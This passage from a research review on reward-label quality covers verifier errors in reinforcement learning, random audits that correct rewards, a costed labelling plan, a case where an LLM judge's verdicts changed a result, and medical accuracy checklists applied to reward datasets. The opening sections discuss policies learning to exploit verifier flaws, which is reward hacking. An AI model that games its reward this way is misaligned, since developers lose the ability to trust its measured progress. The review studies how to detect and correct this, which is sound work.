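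Measuring the error rates separately for confident and hesitant answers would fix this example. The same approach could work for length if developers have enough calibration labels for short and long answers. But developers have to think of each feature first, and the policy can find features that nobody has measured. Gupta and Joshi note that neither of these reward corrections has been tested against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

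Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrong responses that the verifier accepts. It is also not enough to guarantee that a method will reduce these errors without losing correct responses. A rising reward looks the same whether the policy is solving more problems or the verifier is accepting more of its wrong responses. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to correct training. The correction makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely, provided it is stronger than the pressure from the verifier's reward. Their experiments, including one with a language model, support this.

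A simple version of the idea would extend prediction-powered inference to rewards. Suppose people audit a random 5% of responses and adjust the reward for each audited response by adding 20 times the true reward minus the verifier's reward. An accepted wrong answer would then earn 1 if it isn't audited and −19 if it is, which averages to zero. Because the audits are random, this holds for every kind of wrong answer, including kinds nobody has thought to measure.

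The resulting signal is very noisy because most accepted errors still earn full reward and a few receive a huge penalty. Auditing more responses would reduce the noise. Occasional audits may still not be enough if a policy learns a flaw quickly, since Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect verifier on every second step to prevent collapse.

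## Which design suits which kind of reward label, and what should be reported?

Audits can correct a reward only if the audited labels are better than the ones they replace, and how to get a better label depends on the task. A fact checker can establish whether a citation exists, but not which of two poems most users prefer. Developers also have to decide how to split their budget between better labels and more labels.

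### Matching the procedure to the label

Most of these matches draw on both fields, so the last column separates results measured in AI from inferences based on medicine.

| Label | Target condition | Affordable reference standard | Most likely bias | Check that would expose it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and taste | Most users would prefer this response | Independent panel of users, with the split recorded | The panel differs from the users | A second group relabels a random sample | AI: Jha found different majorities among experts and crowd workers |
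| Helpfulness of advice | The user is better off for following it | User ratings after the outcome | Selection bias, because only some users report back | Follow up a random sample of users | AI for delayed ratings, from Liang and colleagues; medical analogy for the check |
| Factual accuracy | The response contains a false claim | A fact checker with access to sources settles disputes | Imperfect reference bias from errors that every rater missed | Fact-check random undisputed responses | AI for the missed errors, from Cecil and Freedman; medical analogy for the check |
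| Code and mathematics | The output is correct | Test suite, answer key or proof checker | Imperfect reference bias from weak tests or strict answer matchers | Run stronger tests on some passes and read some rejections | AI: several experiments with verifiers |
| Safety violations | The response breaks a written rule | Staged panel that applies the rule | Partial verification bias, if the panel sees only flagged responses | Review random unflagged responses | Mostly medical analogy |
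| Long agent tasks | The agent finished the task and did no damage | Three people read the full record, and senior reviewers settle disputes | Imperfect reference bias from convincing false claims of success | Senior reviewers examine random unanimous runs | AI for the design, from Sun and colleagues; medical analogy for the check |

A vote suits matters of taste because discussion would replace people's separate preferences with the group's. An LLM judge is a cheap substitute for votes, but its quality is uncertain. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compared an LLM judge with votes from Chatbot Arena and found they agreed on 68% of pairs. That is close to the 73% agreement among the labellers who trained InstructGPT, so the judge may predict one user's vote almost as well as another user would. The votes also need checking, because Arena had flagged 10,000 of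 them as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results.

Safety teams need larger random samples than the other teams because violations are rare. If one in 200 unflagged responses breaks the rule, a sample of 600 will contain only about three violations.

For agent tasks, reviewers could record a verdict from the screenshots before they read the agent's closing message, which would show how often a claim of success changes a reviewer's mind. This suggestion is an inference from medical blinding.

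### A $40,000 plan for 10,000 factual labels

Suppose a developer has $40,000 and 10,000 responses, and wants to know whether each response contains a factual error. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

- 2,000 of the responses contain an error.
- Two crowd workers label every response separately, at $0.50 a label. Each notices 60% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of sound responses, and their mistakes are independent.
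- A fact checker takes 15 minutes per response, costs $10, and is right 95% of the time.

The price of a first label is realistic for quick judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a price of $0.10 to $0.70 per preference pair, each of which took ten seconds to five minutes to annotate.

| First labels | Responses with an error | Responses without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers object | 720 | 20 | 740 |
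| One worker objects | 960 | 760 | 1,720 |
| Neither objects | 320 | 7,220 | 7,540 |

The developer can then divide the budget as follows.

| Part of the plan | Labels | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two first labels for every response | 20,000 | $10,000 | How often the workers disagree, but not how often both are wrong |
| A fact checker settles each dispute | 1,720 | $17,200 | Which worker objects too often or too rarely |
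| Fact checkers examine 600 random undisputed responses | About 650 | $6,500 | Errors shared by both workers, which checking only disputes would hide |
| Fact checkers label a separate test set of 300 responses | About 630 | $6,300 | The reward model's accuracy without incorporation bias, and the fact checkers' own disagreement |

Settling the disputes leaves about 426 wrong labels, or 4.3%, compared with 12% if one crowd worker had labelled everything. Neither worker noticed 320 of the remaining errors.

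To estimate how many such errors there are, the developer sends fact checkers 500 responses that neither worker objected to and 100 that both objected to. These go into the same queue as the disputed responses, without the first labels, so the fact checkers can't tell which ones are disputed.

The 500 responses contain about 21 missed errors. A fact checker who is right 95% of the time will find 20 of them, but will also report errors in 24 sound responses. The apparent rate of missed errors is then 8.8%, twice the true rate of 4.2%. If a second fact checker separately examines each reported error, the estimate falls to about 4.1%. The plan includes about 50 second checks, which also cover cases where a fact checker overrules both workers.

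The random sample matters most if the workers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each still notices 60% of errors, but they both miss the same 600 errors instead of 320. Disputes fall from 1,720 to 1,160, so agreement rises and settling disputes costs $5,600 less. But 678 labels are now wrong instead of 426, and the developer would find this out only from the fact checks on undisputed responses.

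The test set comes from prompts that appear nowhere else in the plan. Two fact checkers label each response separately, a third settles disagreements, and none of them sees the reward model's scores. About 60 of the 300 responses will contain an error, so a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a poor reward model but not to rank two good ones.

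The developer should choose the reward model's cut-off using labels outside the test set. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, warn that choosing a cut-off on the test data can inflate measured accuracy. The risk is smaller when the data include at least 100 cases with the condition and 100 without it, but this test set has only 60 cases with an error.

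### When more cheap labels are the better purchase

The fact checkers are the most expensive part of the plan and the easiest to replace. A third crowd worker could settle the disputes for $860 instead of $17,200, but this would leave 762 wrong labels instead of 426. The fact checkers thus cost about $49 more for each additional wrong label they remove. With the $16,340 saved, the developer could label another 15,000 responses by the same cheaper method. The developer can therefore have 10,000 labels of which 4.3% are wrong, or 25,000 of which 7.6% are wrong.

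Crowd workers would label 35% of the responses with errors as sound, compared with 18% in the original plan. The larger set is probably better if these missed errors are scattered across topics and styles, but more labels of the same kind will not help if the responses have something in common, such as invented citations.

Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained language models on yes-or-no versions of reading and reasoning tasks, and assumed that a careful label cost ten times as much as a cheap one. The table shows the best mix of labels for each budget when they trained the models on cheap labels first and then on careful ones.

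| Budget, as the number of careful labels it would buy | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With the smallest of these budgets, it was best to buy only cheap labels. At a budget of 257, cheap labels made up nine in ten of the labels but only about half the spending. Careful labels were the better purchase once the developer could afford enough of them for training to approach its limit. Larger models reached that point with fewer labels.

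These results somewhat favour cheap labels, because the cheap labels came from a small model that had already learned the task from 8,000 correct labels. A team starting a new task has no such model, so its cheap labels may be worse. The experiments measured a classifier's accuracy but did not test whether a policy could exploit its remaining errors.

Other experiments gave mixed results. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 original preference labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and then used the probe to label far more pairs. Training on the probe's labels worked about as well as training on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), by contrast, a small reward model did better with 20,000 carefully collected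 human labels than with 240,000 labels from GPT models. The two datasets also contained different prompts and responses, so label quality may explain only part of the result.

The training method also matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) trained reward models on 40,000 simulated annotations, of which 5% to 38% were wrong. Bradley-Terry training worked better than ordinary classification when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. A team that buys cheap, noisy labels should therefore compare training methods before paying for better labels.

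The plan takes time as well as money. It needs about 3,000 fact checks, or 750 hours of work. If the responses were medical and each check cost $50 of a doctor's time, the checks alone would cost $150,000. The Skywork team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, and at that rate the 20,000 first labels would take seven to ten weeks. By then the policy may no longer produce the kind of responses that the annotators labelled.

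*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It recommends more effort per comparison when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons when LLM judges make labels cheap. For most teams, training labels are the sensible place to economise. The random sample and the test set together cost $12,800, and without them the developer could not tell whether the cheaper training labels were good enough.

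### What changed when the judge changed

A clinical study from July 2026 shows how much a measured improvement can depend on the judge. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt meant to stop language models from giving confident medical answers when they lacked important information. The prompt told the models to list what evidence they had and what was missing, and to avoid a definite diagnosis without enough evidence. Four models each answered 300 cases with both a standard prompt and the new one.

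Afrasyab treated the LLM judge, GPT-5.4-nano, as an index test. By its labels, the share of unsafe answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a reduction of 24.7 points. When Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from a different model family, labelled the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 points. Across all 3,534 answers that both judges labelled, GPT-5.4-nano alone labelled 1,147 unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 5 alone labelled 15 unsafe.

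Three physicians then rated samples of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them or what the judges had decided. One sample included many answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe. The physicians could judge 46 of these, and the two whose ratings Afrasyab used called all 46 safe. The third physician called 88% of the answers in this sample unsafe and gave almost identical reasons for most of them, and Afrasyab excluded those ratings. Afrasyab also left out 21 of the sample's 90 answers because they were cut off or impossible to judge. A disproportionate number of these were answers that both judges had called unsafe, so the analysis may have missed some of the most dangerous answers.

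Afrasyab chose another sample of 72 answers without using either judge's labels, so the sample could include unsafe answers that GPT-5.4-nano missed. The physicians could judge 66 of them and found six unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano caught all six, but it also flagged 45% of the safe answers. Because the sample had only six unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano's true sensitivity could be as low as 61%.

These error rates can't correct the main result. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%, the Rogan-Gladen formula turns the 24.7% rate under the new prompt into −37%, which is impossible. The judge must therefore have had a higher specificity on the full set of answers than on this sample, which included many answers from models that had been told to commit to a diagnosis.

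If the judge's error rates had been the same for both prompts, the formula would also have enlarged the reduction, from 24.7 points to 45. The second judge's labels suggest that the true reduction was smaller. A likely explanation is that GPT-5.4-nano wrongly flagged more answers under the standard prompt, because those answers sounded more confident. Crayton's scorer also had different error rates for different prompts.

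Both judges found that the new prompt reduced unsafe answers, but it also made the models less useful. On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash it fell from 75% to 17%. These figures come from another LLM judge, and no physician has checked them. A reward based only on the safety label would have rewarded the models for withholding these diagnoses.

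### What the medical checklists ask

Medical researchers use QUADAS-2 to judge whether a published accuracy study is likely to be biased. Reitsma and colleagues explain how to apply it. Reviewers answer yes, no or unclear to a series of questions, and a "no" tells them to look more closely at a possible bias. These questions concern the reference standard:

- Is it likely to classify the target condition correctly?
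- Did the people who applied it work without knowing the index test result?
- Was the interval between the two tests appropriate?
- Did every participant receive a reference standard, and was it the same one?
- Did the analysis include every participant?

Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues record in *Updating QUADAS* that the original 2003 version of the tool also accepted verification of a random selection of participants. That exception is important for reward labels because few developers have the resources to verify everything.

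The University of Bristol announced a revised tool, QUADAS-3, in February 2026. Reviewers using it assess each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. Separate assessments would suit reward datasets, because labels that give a fair estimate of one model's accuracy can give a biased estimate for a model that helped produce them.

*STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains that researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and say why they chose it. They should also state how they handled unclear and missing results, what the reference standard's assessors knew, and how many participants remained at each stage. The checklist's item on blinding gives readers information they need to judge the result, but does not require researchers to blind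 anyone.

In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published an extension for AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items. The additions cover who labelled the data, what expertise the labellers had, and whether outsiders can audit the AI system's outputs. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing detectors of AI-written text, already applies the checklist outside clinical diagnosis.

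A study can satisfy a reporting checklist and still have a poor reference standard. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference label came from people reading the same image as the AI system, and one other study gave too little information to tell. Hiding the AI system's output from those readers would not have helped them see disease that the image did not show.

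One family of commercial software had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was a reading of the same dental X-rays, and 47.9% when it was a blinded reading of three-dimensional scans. The two studies also differed in size and in their patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap. For reward labels, the equivalent question is whether the annotators had evidence that the model lacked.

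### Questions for a reward dataset

The table adapts the medical questions to reward labels and answers them for the $40,000 plan.

| Question | Medical basis | Answer for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged each response? | STARD-AI | Two crowd workers, and fact checkers for some responses |
| What did they see? | QUADAS-2 and STARD 2015 | The response and any source they could find, but no model scores or other people's labels |
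| How did disputes end? | Follows from describing the reference standard in full | One fact checker decided each of the 1,720 disputes |
| Which responses did someone check, and why? | QUADAS-2 | All disputes, 500 random responses with no objection and 100 with two |
| What did the team drop? | STARD 2015 | Nothing, because "can't tell" is a separate label |
| Can outsiders see the individual labels? | Extends STARD-AI's items on data access | Yes, with an anonymous code for each rater |

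Researchers can use individual labels to repeat much of the analysis, estimate each rater's error rates, train on soft labels, or test whether disagreements cluster in certain topics. The files from Afrasyab's study include the physicians' individual ratings, even the set Afrasyab excluded, so anyone who has them can also check whether the exclusion changed the result. For now researchers have to request the files, but Afrasyab plans to put them in a public archive on publication.

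*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use. A reward dataset needs far fewer items, and answering them takes little work if the team keeps records from the start. The answers may be impossible to reconstruct later, because a dataset that contains only final labels doesn't show who disagreed or which responses the team removed.
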